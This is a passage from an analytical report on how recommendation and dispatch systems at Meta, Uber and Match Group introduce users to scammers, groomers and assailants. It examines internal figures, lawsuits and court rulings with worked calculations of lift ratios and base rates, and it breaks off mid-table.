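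Race is harder to measure because Meta has to estimate it. If 70 percent of the people who see an advertisement are Black and 30 percent are white, and the estimate is wrong for one in five people in each group, Meta would count 62 percent as Black (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30), and the audience would look more balanced than it is. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) studies such errors and points out that Meta measures racial skew with estimated race but delivers advertisements using much richer summaries of its users. The delivery system could therefore respond to differences between groups that the measurement partly misses.

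### Scam advertisements

An advertising system does harm when it fails to show job advertisements to people who would benefit, and also when it shows scams to people who will believe them. Reuters reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes describes one case in which Facebook and Instagram advertisements led users into WhatsApp groups, where people in China posed as American investment advisers and sold them overpriced stock. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds.

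Meta estimated in internal documents that in late 2024 it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and earning about $7 billion a year from them. A broader estimate, which included advertisements for banned goods, came to 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called that figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true one was lower, but he declined to provide it.

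Reuters does not report how many more scam advertisements Meta shows to people who have clicked on one, but even a moderate increase would concentrate the danger on those people. If, hypothetically, scams made up 6 percent of the advertisements shown to the one user in ten who had clicked on one, and 2 percent of those shown to everyone else, that tenth of users would see a quarter of all the scams.

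Meta's system bans advertisers only when it calculates at least a 95 percent probability of fraud. Meta charges suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, which it calls a penalty bid. Stone said that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But the penalty may also restrict scam advertisements to the users most likely to click on them. Suppose a scammer will pay $1 per click and needs to offer 2 cents per showing to win. The advertisement can win when the user has at least a 2 percent chance of clicking. If the penalty halves the value of the bid, that chance must be at least 4 percent, so fewer people see the scam, but they are the ones most likely to respond. The published documents don't show whether the penalty had this effect.

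Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz also ran test advertisements that promised a return of 10 percent a week. They appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and brought dozens of inquiries. Horwitz told those who responded that it was a test. This showed that an obvious scam could get past Meta's checks, but not whether Meta sends scams to susceptible people. To test that, researchers could set up matched pairs of accounts, have one account in each pair click on suspicious advertisements while the other ignores them, and count how many each sees afterwards.

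### Data from inside the platforms

Audits can't measure how often real users receive a dangerous introduction, which is the most important number for prevention. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask the largest platforms for public data, such as posts and follower counts. Since October 29, 2025, they can also apply to a national regulator for the platforms' internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and are studying a serious risk to people in the EU. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data or propose an alternative.

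By the end of 2025, the law had produced clearer evidence of platforms obstructing researchers than of platforms causing harm. In October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data, which left the researchers with partial or unreliable information. Meta denied breaking the law. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

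With Instagram's internal data, researchers could answer questions that 5Rights and Fairplay could not. They could count how many unknown adults Instagram suggested to Danish teenagers in a given month, how many of those adults the teenagers followed, and how many they later blocked or reported. They could then compare the results with those for 30-year-olds. But they would have to rely on the ages in Instagram's records, so a child who signed up with an adult birth date would count as an adult.

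## Company records on recommending accounts and groups

Meta's staff have already counted some of what outside researchers want to measure. In June 2019, executives shared an internal report called "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented it in court in May 2025, in an antitrust case over Meta's purchase of Instagram, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025). Records like this cover real users, including children, on a scale that no test-account audit can match. But many are public only because someone suing Meta chose to use them.

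### Minors recommended to suspected groomers

Meta's staff used the word "groomers" for accounts they had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 27 percent of the follow recommendations that Instagram gave these accounts, but only 7 percent of those it gave to all adults. The lift ratio is therefore

**27% ÷ 7% ≈ 3.9**

"All adults" includes the groomers themselves, so a comparison with other adults would give a slightly higher ratio.

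Over three months, Instagram recommended nearly 2 million minors to groomers. If it had recommended minors to groomers only as often as to adults in general, the total would have been about 2 million × 7/27, or 520,000. The higher rate therefore accounts for about 1.5 million of the 2 million. A lift ratio of 1 would not make the system safe, because it would still have recommended about half a million minors to groomers.

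In *Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Bridgette Norring (2026) quotes more of Meta's findings, including that 22 percent of the recommendations to groomers led to a follow request. Norring, who became a campaigner after her son died of fentanyl poisoning, calculates that about 440,000 children received such requests, which assumes one recommendation per child. If Instagram recommended some children to ten groomers each, those children may have received several requests while others received none. In that case, there could have been more than 440,000 requests, sent to fewer than 440,000 children.

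The ratio also depends on how Meta identified groomers. If following many minors was one of the signs, part of the difference comes from the definition, because anyone who follows many minors, such as a youth football coach, will probably be suggested more of them. Comparing groomers with harmless adults who followed as many minors would show how much of the difference remains.

Meta was also unsure which users were minors. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) quotes a 2018 internal report as stating that Instagram did "not collect ages of users". Many children claim to be adults. If the same share of minors passed as adults in both sets of recommendations, the ratio would stay the same, but the true total would exceed 2 million.

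### How predicting follows creates the pattern

In a 2019 Meta test, Instagram recommended a minor as a top suggestion to an account that behaved like a groomer's. Staff investigated and concluded that the recommendation algorithms had "worked as intended".

The software can do this without identifying anyone as a groomer or a child. Suppose a man follows five girls at the same school. Their classmates follow them too, so Instagram's software adds the classmates to the accounts it might suggest to him. It predicts that he is likely to follow them because he has followed similar accounts. Filtering doesn't remove the classmates because they have broken no rules. Each one he follows makes similar suggestions more likely.

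A simple calculation can reproduce the gap in Meta's figures. Suppose every adult has a pool of 100 candidates, of whom 7 are minors, and the system recommends accounts in proportion to the predicted chance of a follow:

| User | Chance of following a suggested minor | Chance of following a suggested adult | Minors' share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Groomer | 20% | 4% | 27% |

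For the groomer, the minors' share is 7 × 20 ÷ (7 × 20 + 93 × 4), or 27 percent. The chances are invented, but they show that a fivefold difference in predicted interest is enough to produce the gap. A smaller difference could produce it in a system that shows only the highest-scoring accounts.

A New Mexico judge accepted this general explanation in August 2026. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) covers the part of the state's case against Meta that the judge heard without a jury. The judge found that Meta's systems recommend vulnerable children to sexual predators, and predators to children, when the systems predict that this will lead to engagement. The evidence included Meta's June 2019 finding that users who follow minors receive suggestions of similar accounts and photographs of teenagers. Arturo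 Béjar, who later tested Instagram's Teen Accounts, told the court that if a user was interested in little girls, Instagram would "be really good at connecting you with little girls".

### Two percentages and two dates

The judgment also cites a June 2019 document, but it gives the figure as 26 percent, not 27, and the wording is different. The 26 percent is the share of teenagers among the people Instagram recommended to groomers, while the 27 percent is the share of those recommendations that were of minors. Someone Instagram recommended twice might count once in the first figure and twice in the second. Using 26 percent would lower the lift ratio only to 3.7.

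The disagreement about dates matters more. A brief from school districts suing Meta and other companies, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), dates the 2 million minors and the 22 percent to 2023, and After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* repeats that date. But Norring quotes the same words, "nearly 2 million minors in the last three months," alongside the 27 and 7 percent, and Bloomberg Law places all three figures in the June 2019 report. The 2 million almost certainly belongs to 2019, and the school districts may have taken it from a later document that repeated the old figures. Anyone who accepts both dates will count the same children twice and wrongly conclude that the number hadn't changed in four years.

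### Friend suggestions and abusive contact

In an internal chat in October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know (PYMK), Facebook's friend recommender, "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram’s algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment* quotes a news report with a slightly different figure, in which an employee attributed 75 percent of all inappropriate contact between adults and minors to the feature. Another employee asked why Meta had not "just turned off PYMK between adults and children". Executives reportedly rejected a proposal to stop recommending adults to minors.

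Neither percentage shows whether a suggested friend was more dangerous than one a child met in another way. That depends on how many of all friendships between adults and minors began with a suggestion. Suppose there are 1,000 such friendships, of which 100 break the rules, and suggestions produced 80 of those 100:

| Friendships that began with a suggestion | Share of these that break the rules | Share of other friendships that break the rules |
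|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 20% | 3.3% |

The employee's 80 percent figure is consistent with both the first case, in which suggested friends are no riskier than others, and the second, in which they are six times as risky.

Turning off the feature would also have prevented less than 80 percent of the abusive connections if some adults had found children through searches or groups instead. If half of them had, it would have prevented 40 percent. That would still be a very large effect for one change to a list of suggestions, so the message is important evidence despite its vagueness. But it is one employee's remark in a chat, and a short quotation can't show how anyone arrived at the number.

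Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, described another internal document to the jury. According to Hughes, it identified about 8 million accounts known for inappropriate interactions with children. About 31 percent of these accounts' friends were minors, and Levine said the accounts had found them through the recommendation algorithm. Because this figure is a share of friends rather than recommendations, it can't be compared directly with the 27 percent on Instagram.

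In a 2022 audit, Meta's staff found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potential violators to teenagers in a single day, according to the school districts' brief. Potential violators were accounts that Meta suspected of inappropriate interactions with children. Many of these suspicions may have been wrong, but even if only one account in ten was dangerous, Instagram would have recommended 140,000 dangerous accounts to teenagers that day.

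The 1.4 million figure counts suspect accounts over one day, while the earlier figure counts minors over three months, so it doesn't show that the problem had grown since 2019. Calculating a lift ratio from it would require knowing how often Instagram recommended the same accounts to adults.

Estimates of total abuse on Meta's platforms also vary widely. Yuan (2026), in *Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic,' expert testifies*, cites a 2020 document estimating that 500,000 underage Instagram accounts a day experienced inappropriate interactions in English-language markets alone. The news report that beSpacific quotes gives an employee estimate of 100,000 children harassed a day. Different definitions may explain the gap. Both figures include abuse regardless of how the adult and child met, so neither measures the effect of recommendations.

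### What the New Mexico judge found

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that recommended connections between adults and adolescents on Meta's platforms create "the most significant harm" when it comes to grooming, sextortion (usually a threat to expose someone's sexual images) and other exploitation. The judge also found that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion.

A comparison of Meta's services supports the ranking. Instagram and Facebook recommend people and content, but WhatsApp doesn't. Because WhatsApp doesn't recommend predators to adolescents, the judge decided that it was not a contributing cause and left it out of the orders. The orders forbid Meta from recommending minors to adults they aren't connected with. The judge considered that recommendations, rather than private messaging itself, created most of the risk from communication on Facebook and Instagram.

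The comparison is useful because people can send abusive messages on all three services. But WhatsApp also differs in other ways. People generally need someone's phone number to message them there, and encryption makes abuse harder for Meta to see. An adult who meets a child on Instagram can also move the conversation to WhatsApp. The comparison therefore supports the view that recommendations matter for first contact, but it can't show how much exploitation would disappear without them, and the judge gave no estimate.

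The ruling also doesn't independently confirm Meta's internal figures. The judge relied on the June 2019 report and the October 2020 message, so citing the judgment alongside them counts the same evidence twice. The ruling does add the opinion of a judge who heard witnesses from both sides over two trials.

### Meta's replies

After the FTC presented the 2019 report, Meta complained of "out-of-context and years-old documents". It told Bloomberg that in 2018 it had begun restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021 it introduced technology to identify such adults from signs such as a teenager having blocked them. It says it doesn't recommend these accounts to teenagers, or teenagers to them. It also pointed to the Teen Accounts it launched in 2024.

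The documents' age is a good reason not to use the 3.9 to describe Instagram today. The New Mexico judge accepted that Meta had made "significant improvements" during the case. But the 27 percent comes from the year after Meta began restricting recommendations, and the 1.4 million from the year after it introduced the new technology. According to the school districts' brief, Meta also knew that, until at least the end of 2023, People You May Know was still recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults and those adults to minors. In 2025, outside audits found that Instagram was still suggesting unknown adults to Teen Accounts.

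One explanation is that Meta often failed to apply its own rules. Hughes reports that in 2023 Kevin Martin, Meta's head of global policy, listed the company's limits on risky adults in an email and wrote that Meta had never enforced them. Levine told the jury that the email was "quite astonishing".

Concerns about growth also delayed at least one protection. In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Only the growth team objected, predicting 2.2 percent fewer daily teenage users after five years, and Meta did not launch the change that year. The company had estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The school districts multiply this by 365 and blame a year's delay for 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults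 and minors. Their figure assumes that the daily estimate held all year and that every interaction involved an adult.

Meta's complaint about context is harder to assess. The FTC was using the report to argue that Meta had underfunded safety at Instagram after buying it, and the judge asked the FTC's lawyers to move faster. Neither fact changes what Meta's staff counted. Still, Norring describes her collection of records from several companies as "just a small fraction" of what is public, and she chose them to support a campaign. Selection is a bigger problem for a single chat message, which a colleague may have corrected a minute later, than for the 27 and 7 percent figures, which come from the same analysis. Meta could resolve the objection about the data's age, and much of the objection about context, by publishing the same two percentages for 2026 and its definition of a groomer.

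At the New Mexico trial, Meta's lawyer Leslie Pope pointed out that Levine had not named any company that does better. In 2019, she said, Apple sent 205 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, while Meta sent millions. Levine replied that he was there to evaluate Meta on its own. Still, the lack of similar figures from other platforms doesn't mean they are safer, because a company that never counts dangerous introductions has no damaging report for a court to find.

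### Suggestions to join extremist groups

Facebook also recommends groups, and joining one can introduce a user to thousands of strangers at once. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, who found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, so outsiders would have struggled to study them.

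According to the presentation, 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups were "due to our recommendation tools", mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Lee concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". Horwitz and Seetharaman don't make clear whether the 64 percent covers only Germany, though other employees told them the problem was not unique to that country.

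This figure has the same weakness as the 80 percent for friend suggestions. If recommendations also produced 64 percent of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was not favouring extremist groups, though it was still sending them members. The harm also depends on who joined. Someone who already belongs to five extremist groups may change little by joining a sixth, while a newcomer may meet extremists for the first time. Facebook could have counted newcomers and existing members separately.

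A Facebook team later proposed recommending a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. The team warned that its ideas might reduce engagement and called some of them "antigrowth". Facebook eventually disbanded the team. When the presentation became public, the company declined to say how it had dealt with Lee's findings, but a spokeswoman said it had "learned a lot since 2016" and had strengthened its policies. A few months earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said the company tried not to recommend groups that break its rules or are polarising.

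After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook cancelled plans to resume recommending civic and health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog. Facebook could use a halt like this to estimate how many people would join extremist groups without recommendations. If joins fell by 64 percent when recommendations stopped, almost nobody who would have joined through them joined another way. If joins fell by only 20 percent, about two-thirds of those people joined anyway. Facebook would have to separate the effect of the halt from the effects of removing groups and imposing new rules, which it also did after the attack.

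## Company records and trials on rides and dates

Meta's staff counted dangerous introductions after Instagram had made them. Uber tries to estimate the danger before it matches a driver with a rider, using software called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD) that scores possible pairings. This is a rare example of a company directly measuring the risk of a particular pairing.

### How Uber scores a ride

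Uber's data scientists reported in 2016 that safety incidents were rare but predictable. *Uber’s Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation that used internal documents and sealed court records, reports that by 2017 a team was building a model with 43 predictors. These included passenger feedback about a "creepy driver", earlier incidents, and the number of bars near the pickup point. Uber had found that attacks typically happen late at night and at weekends, and that intoxicated passengers are especially vulnerable.

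The score is for a particular driver and rider in a particular setting, so the same driver can score differently with another rider or at another hour. Uber's head of safety for the Americas gives an example in a company statement, *Uber’s record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025). When a first-time Uber user orders a ride late at night near bars and clubs, the software may favour an experienced driver with good feedback from such trips. Nilles writes that S-RAD does not flag "high risk" drivers.

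Risk is only one consideration, because dispatch also takes account of distance and of how many drivers and riders are nearby. A simple formula shows how a system could weigh risk against waiting time:

**cost of a pairing = minutes until pickup + w × risk score**

Suppose one driver is 2 minutes away with a risk score of 0.81, and another is 6 minutes away with a score of 0.40. The software adds the minutes to w times the score and picks the driver with the lower total. If w is 5, the totals are 6.05 and 8, so it sends the nearer driver. If w is 20, they are 18.2 and 14, so it sends the safer one. Uber's method is surely more complicated, but the company still has to decide how many minutes of waiting a lower risk is worth.

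According to a 2024 internal document that Steel quotes, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Every nearby driver may have scored high for risk, so that even the best available pairing was risky. Or a safer driver may have been a few minutes further away, and Uber put speed first. The quotation doesn't show how often each happened.

Uber tested the tool in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic service. Steel does not report how many trips the tool flagged, which is needed to judge this result. If it flagged 1 percent of trips, those trips were 15 times as likely as the average trip to involve a sexual assault, but if it flagged 15 percent, it did no better than picking trips at random. A later presentation called the tool potentially the "most effective intervention for preventing sexual assaults",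 and by 2022 Uber was using it across the United States.

### What Uber's figures count

Uber made 6.3 billion trips in the United States from 2017 to 2022. The rate of sexual assault on those trips depends heavily on what one counts:

| Reports counted | Number | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 1 in 16,000 |
| The five serious categories Uber publishes | 12,522 | 1 in 500,000 |
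| The most serious | About 1,260 | 1 in 5 million |

The first figure became public only when Steel obtained the court records. Nilles told the Times that about 75 percent of those reports were "less serious", such as flirting or remarks about someone's appearance. That still leaves about 100,000 reports, eight times the number Uber had published. Part of the gap exists because Uber tracks 21 categories but publishes only five, leaving out threats of sexual violence, for example. Other reports may be false or in the wrong category, since Uber had not audited most of them. But employees acknowledged that many victims never report, in some cases because the driver knows where they live.

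Nilles credits S-RAD with a 10 percent reduction in the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports, as part of a 44 percent fall in serious reports between 2017 and 2022. The two percentages measure different things, but even if they applied to the same reports, S-RAD would account for only about 6 of the 44 points. A rate that fell from 100 to 56 with the tool would have fallen to about 62 without it. Other safety measures or the pandemic, which kept people out of bars for part of the period, could explain the rest.

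Nilles doesn't describe the comparison behind the 10 percent figure. If Uber compared riders within the same city, interference may have exaggerated the benefit. If the figure is right, it is a large benefit for a change that most riders never notice. Reports averaged about 67,000 a year, so a 10 percent cut would mean roughly 6,700 fewer.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1 percent of trips held 20 percent of the most serious incidents. A billion trips would then divide like this:

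| | Trips | Most serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 10 million | 40 | 1 in 250,000 |
| All other trips | 990 million | 160 | 1 in 6.2 million |

The flagged trips are about 25 times as dangerous as the others, which would make this an excellent predictor. Yet 249,999 of every 250,000 flagged trips would end without such an incident. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which an event is so rare that even a good warning system gives nearly all false alarms.

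The problem is less severe for more common kinds of harm. With the same concentration, 1 in 25,000 flagged trips would lead to a report in Uber's five published categories, and about 1 in 800 to some report of assault or misconduct. Uber's statement explains the limits of S-RAD using the 1 in 5 million figure, which makes prediction look hardest.

Uber could respond to a high score by blocking the trip, warning the rider or sending a different driver. Blocking has the biggest downside. In the example, refusing all 10 million flagged trips would prevent at most 40 of the most serious incidents. If more than 1 in 250,000 of the refused riders came to similar harm while walking home or driving drunk, blocking would do more harm than good. Nilles makes this argument against refusing all late-night requests from bars, which would leave many people stranded.

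Stranding can endanger riders. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber liable for a driver's negligence and awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died on a California highway after the driver pulled over, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). No dispatch software had refused her a ride, so the case doesn't show how often blocking would lead to deaths. Nilles's argument also applies only to refusing the trip, so it doesn't justify keeping a risky pairing when another driver is close by.

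A warning would let riders act on information the software lacks, such as whether a friend is coming along. They could cancel, or share their location with someone. But with 250,000 warnings for each very serious incident, riders would soon ignore them, and those who took them seriously might decide to drive drunk instead. A passenger who has fallen asleep in the back seat can't act on a warning. Warnings would also be unfair to many drivers, whose scores partly reflect whether there is a bar nearby. And if a rider cancels, the driver may get the next person in the queue, as Karl moved on to Dora when a friend warned Clara.

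Uber also had a commercial reason to say little about risk. According to a presentation that Steel quotes, publishing the days and times of attacks could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Uber may also have had the reason Nilles gave, which was that it did not want to deter people from taking a ride and so push them towards more dangerous options.

Sending a different driver is much less disruptive, so it can be worthwhile even when nearly every alarm is false. Suppose it adds 2 minutes to each flagged trip and halves the risk. Across 10 million flagged trips, riders would wait an extra 20 million minutes. That would prevent 20 of the most serious incidents and about 6,300 reports of all kinds, or one report for roughly every 50 hours of waiting. The calculation assumes that a safer driver is available, which may not be true outside a bar at 3 a.m.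 It also assumes that the first driver is less dangerous with another rider. If he is equally dangerous with everyone, sending a different driver only moves the risk to his next rider.

### A score of 0.81

Jaylynn Dean took an Uber in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023 and said the driver raped her. Uber removed him because it bars its drivers from having sex with passengers, but it argued at trial that she had consented, according to Daily Journal's *Lyft sexual assault cases consolidated as Uber hit with $8.5M verdict*. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* reports that evidence at trial showed S-RAD had scored the trip 0.81 out of 1 and Uber had sent the driver without warning her.

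The score of 0.81 was a strong signal if one trip in 10,000 scores as high, but unremarkable if one in five does. It can't be the probability of an assault, because four in five trips with that score would then end in one. ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial* reports that the driver had five-star ratings and that Uber's lawyers said he had passed several background checks. Much of the score therefore probably came from the setting or the pairing, not from his record.

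In February 2026 the jury awarded Dean $8.5 million. It found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent, meaning that Uber's conduct had led her to reasonably believe he was acting for the company. It rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and that the app's design was defective, and it awarded none of the $120 million she had sought in punitive damages.

The finding on agency doesn't depend on the score, so Uber would be just as liable for a trip that scored 0.01. The jury's rejection of the other claims doesn't show that S-RAD was adequate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026), the design claim concerned the app's lack of mandatory dashboard cameras and of a way for women to request women drivers.

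Uber said it would appeal, objecting to the judge's instructions to the jury. Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al* reports that in March Uber asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Arizona law does not make a company liable for someone who only appears to be its employee. In October 2026, Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* still counted the verdict as a win for passengers.

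Other juries have reached different results. In September 2025 a California jury found Uber negligent but found that its negligence was not a substantial factor in a 2016 assault, which took place two years before the first test of S-RAD. In April 2026 a North Carolina jury awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her thigh in 2019. Best Law Firms' *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* quotes the judge's ruling that Uber had a duty to carry riders safely and breached that duty whenever a driver assaulted a rider. Under that rule, too, a passenger can win without proving anything about dispatch.

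Uber had picked the North Carolina case for trial, and it vowed to appeal. Its lead lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the company was "in no way deterred" (*Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts*, 2026). Uber then settled with a Texas woman just before opening statements in the next federal trial (Law360, *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*). Uber faced over 500 similar cases in California's state courts in February 2026, and more than 3,300 were pending in federal court in April.

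### Drivers with earlier complaints

Some risks should be measured per driver rather than per trip. In 2017 Uber's data scientists found that incidents were 12 times more likely if a driver had previous reports of sexual misconduct, according to The Star's *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* (2025), a reprint of another New York Times investigation. If the usual rate of serious reports is 1 in 500,000 trips, the rate for such a driver would be about 1 in 42,000. The risk to any one rider is still tiny, but if the driver makes 5,000 more trips, the chance of at least one serious report is about 11 percent.

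The true chance may be lower. Drivers who make more trips get more complaints of every kind, so if the data scientists didn't adjust for the number of trips, part of the figure of 12 comes from how much these drivers work. Even at 11 percent, barring every driver with a previous report would remove about eight drivers who would never have a serious report for every one who would.

Uber responds to complaints by adding "notations" to a driver's record, and it bans drivers who reach three. The number it adds depends on how serious the report is and how much evidence supports it. An employee investigates the more serious reports. For most others, such as reports of flirting or leering, the driver gets an automated warning that he doesn't have to acknowledge. Uber says that many reports are too vague to act on and that some passengers invent complaints to get a refund. Its records are also incomplete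 because passengers rated only 46 percent of trips, according to a 2021 presentation.

For its teenage service, Uber accepts only drivers with no reports of sexual misconduct. Dingell (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked the company why it doesn't apply this rule to everyone. A fair answer is that a driver would then lose his livelihood over one false report, whereas now he loses only his teenage passengers. That is a reason to match drivers to trips more selectively, and Uber could extend the principle to other vulnerable riders, such as people leaving bars alone.

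In August 2022 a passenger in Florida reported that her driver had asked to follow her on Instagram, then seemed to wait nearby to get her return trip. Uber classified this as flirting and emailed him educational videos. The next week another passenger accused him of rape, which he denied, saying the sex was consensual. Dispatch that favours nearby drivers gives a driver some control over whom he meets. Uber could prevent this tactic without a risk score by never again pairing a driver with someone who has complained about him.

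Stronger evidence of danger can also emerge after the match. Steel describes a trip in Houston in December 2023 that should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours. Uber's systems recorded the detours and contacted the passenger three times, but she did not answer. She later reported that the driver had raped her. He had already been accused twice of making inappropriate comments. In an internal report, Uber asked whether its "actions (or lack of actions)" were defensible.

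A dangerous driver can also move to another company. Lyft barred a driver in Oklahoma after a passenger accused him of rape in 2019, and by the next year he was driving for Uber. Two months after the companies announced a programme to share the names of banned drivers, he picked up an intoxicated woman, and a jury later convicted him of sexual battery. Uber said Lyft had never notified it about him, and Lyft declined to comment.

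### Stephen Matthews on Hinge

Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish, so it was better placed to keep track of people across apps. Since 2019 it has recorded every user reported for rape or assault on any of its apps in a central database called Sentinel, according to The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025), the result of an 18-month investigation by the Dating Apps Reporting Project. Company insiders said that by 2022 Sentinel was collecting hundreds of serious incidents a week.

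When an app bans someone for a serious offence, Sentinel stores the person's phone number and email address and is supposed to block anyone who uses either again. It also stores photographs, birth dates and internet addresses, but internal documents show that Match Group did not use these to ban people who turned up on another of its apps. OkCupid had a stronger tool that could automatically ban any profile with a previously banned phone number or photograph. Michael Lawrie, who led safety at OkCupid, said that Match Group never gave its other brands a team of investigators comparable to OkCupid's. Hinge told Match Group's central safety team that it had "no way to find" the original profile of someone who had created several.

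Stephen Matthews, a cardiologist in Denver, drugged and assaulted women he met through dating apps. According to six women's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), one woman reported him to Hinge on September 29, 2020, the day after their first date, and Hinge confirmed it had received her report. On January 30, 2021, Hinge recommended him to her again. She reported him a second time and sent a link to his profile. Hinge replied that it had already banned him, would ban him again, and had taken steps to ensure he "permanently stays off Hinge".

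Matthews was still on Hinge in the autumn of 2022, when a former classmate from medical school saw his profile. Hinge was promoting him as a Standout, a popular profile that its software expects a particular user to like. Software that predicts attraction could easily favour a smiling doctor, just as VK's model counts an added friend as a success whatever happens next. In January 2023 he was on the app four days after another woman reported him for rape. He stayed on it until police arrested him in March 2023. In August 2024 a jury convicted him of 35 counts involving 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life in prison.

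Accounts of how he kept returning partly differ. The complaint alleges that he used his real name, the same photographs and his own phone number. If he kept his number, Sentinel should have caught him without any new technology. But CPR News' *Hinge and Tinder ignored Denver women’s complaints about serial rapist, lawsuit alleges* (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that he could create new profiles by changing his email address and phone number. In that case, Hinge would have needed to compare photographs or names to detect him.

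A working ban would not have protected two of the six women, whom Matthews assaulted in January and mid-September 2020, before the first report that the complaint describes. He assaulted the other four between the spring of 2021 and January 2023. He might have found victims elsewhere if Match Group had banned him, but the company controls at least half of the online dating market, so a ban across all its apps would have removed most of his easiest ways to meet strangers.

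The reporters also tested whether bans work. Starting in April 2024, they created Tinder accounts, reported them for sexual assault and waited for Tinder to ban them. They could then open new accounts on Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish with the same name, birthday and photographs, using evasion techniques described in online guides. The test shows that a banned person can return with little skill, but it doesn't measure how many do.

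In December 2025 the reporters tried again and could still rejoin all of these apps except Tinder under the same identity, according to Pulitzer Center (2025). Tinder had begun asking some new users for a video selfie to confirm that they match their photographs. This check catches people who use someone else's pictures, but Matthews used his own, so it would have stopped him only if Tinder had also compared his face with those of banned users.

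### Match Group's answers and the lawsuits

Match Group told the reporters that it takes every report seriously and will "vigilantly remove and block accounts" that break its rules. It didn't dispute that it had kept records of harm without sharing them. In 2020 it promised a public report on harm connected with its apps, but had not published one by February 2025. In a 2021 slide, its safety team acknowledged that it couldn't use its categories for banned users to answer the public's biggest question: "Am I likely to be harmed on my ..." Without a count of both assaults and dates, nobody can calculate a rate to compare with Uber's.

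*Match Group’s rape problem* (MacLellan, 2025) reports that a shareholder drew on the investigation to sue Match Group's directors on the company's behalf in August 2025. Law360's *Match Group Hit With Del. Suit Over Dating App Safety* reports that another shareholder has sued for access to board records to find out whether directors properly monitored reports of assault. These cases concern what the directors did and disclosed, so their outcomes may not settle what Match Group owes the people it matches.

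The six women filed suit in Denver in December 2025 against Matthews, Match Group, Hinge, Tinder, and IAC, the companies' former parent. Match Group responded that any report of sexual assault is "heartbreaking and deeply concerning" and that it continues to invest heavily in safety. *Jane Doe v Hinge*, a page by C.A. Goldberg, one of the women's law firms, now lists nine plaintiffs.

Their main obstacle is Section 230. In 2019 one of their lawyers, Carrie Goldberg, lost a similar case against the dating app Grindr because courts held that the law protected the company. In the new complaint, they try to avoid this by blaming Hinge for bans that didn't work and for recommending a man it knew to be dangerous, not for anything he wrote in his profile. They also list safer designs that wouldn't require Hinge to monitor content, such as refusing a banned phone number or photograph. The judge in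 the Omegle case accepted a similar distinction between matching people and publishing what they say, but that ruling doesn't bind a court in Colorado.

The companies have filed two motions to dismiss, according to *Hinge and Match Group File Motions to Dismiss Lawsuit* (May 2026), an account by Dormer Harpring, another of the women's law firms. One relies on the apps' terms of use, which the companies say require users to sue in Dallas. No ruling on either motion had been reported by early December 2026, so no court has yet tested the women's account of what Hinge knew.

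### What the companies knew

The Pennsylvania driver in the table below received three complaints in 15 days in early 2023. In March a 16-year-old girl got into his car, and she says in a lawsuit that he groped and forcibly kissed her. Uber said that at least one of the earlier complaints came from a customer with a history of fraudulent claims.

| | Dean's driver | Pennsylvania driver | Matthews |
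|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Passed background checks, five-star ratings | A racial slur and two reports of alarming behaviour | A report of rape in September 2020 |
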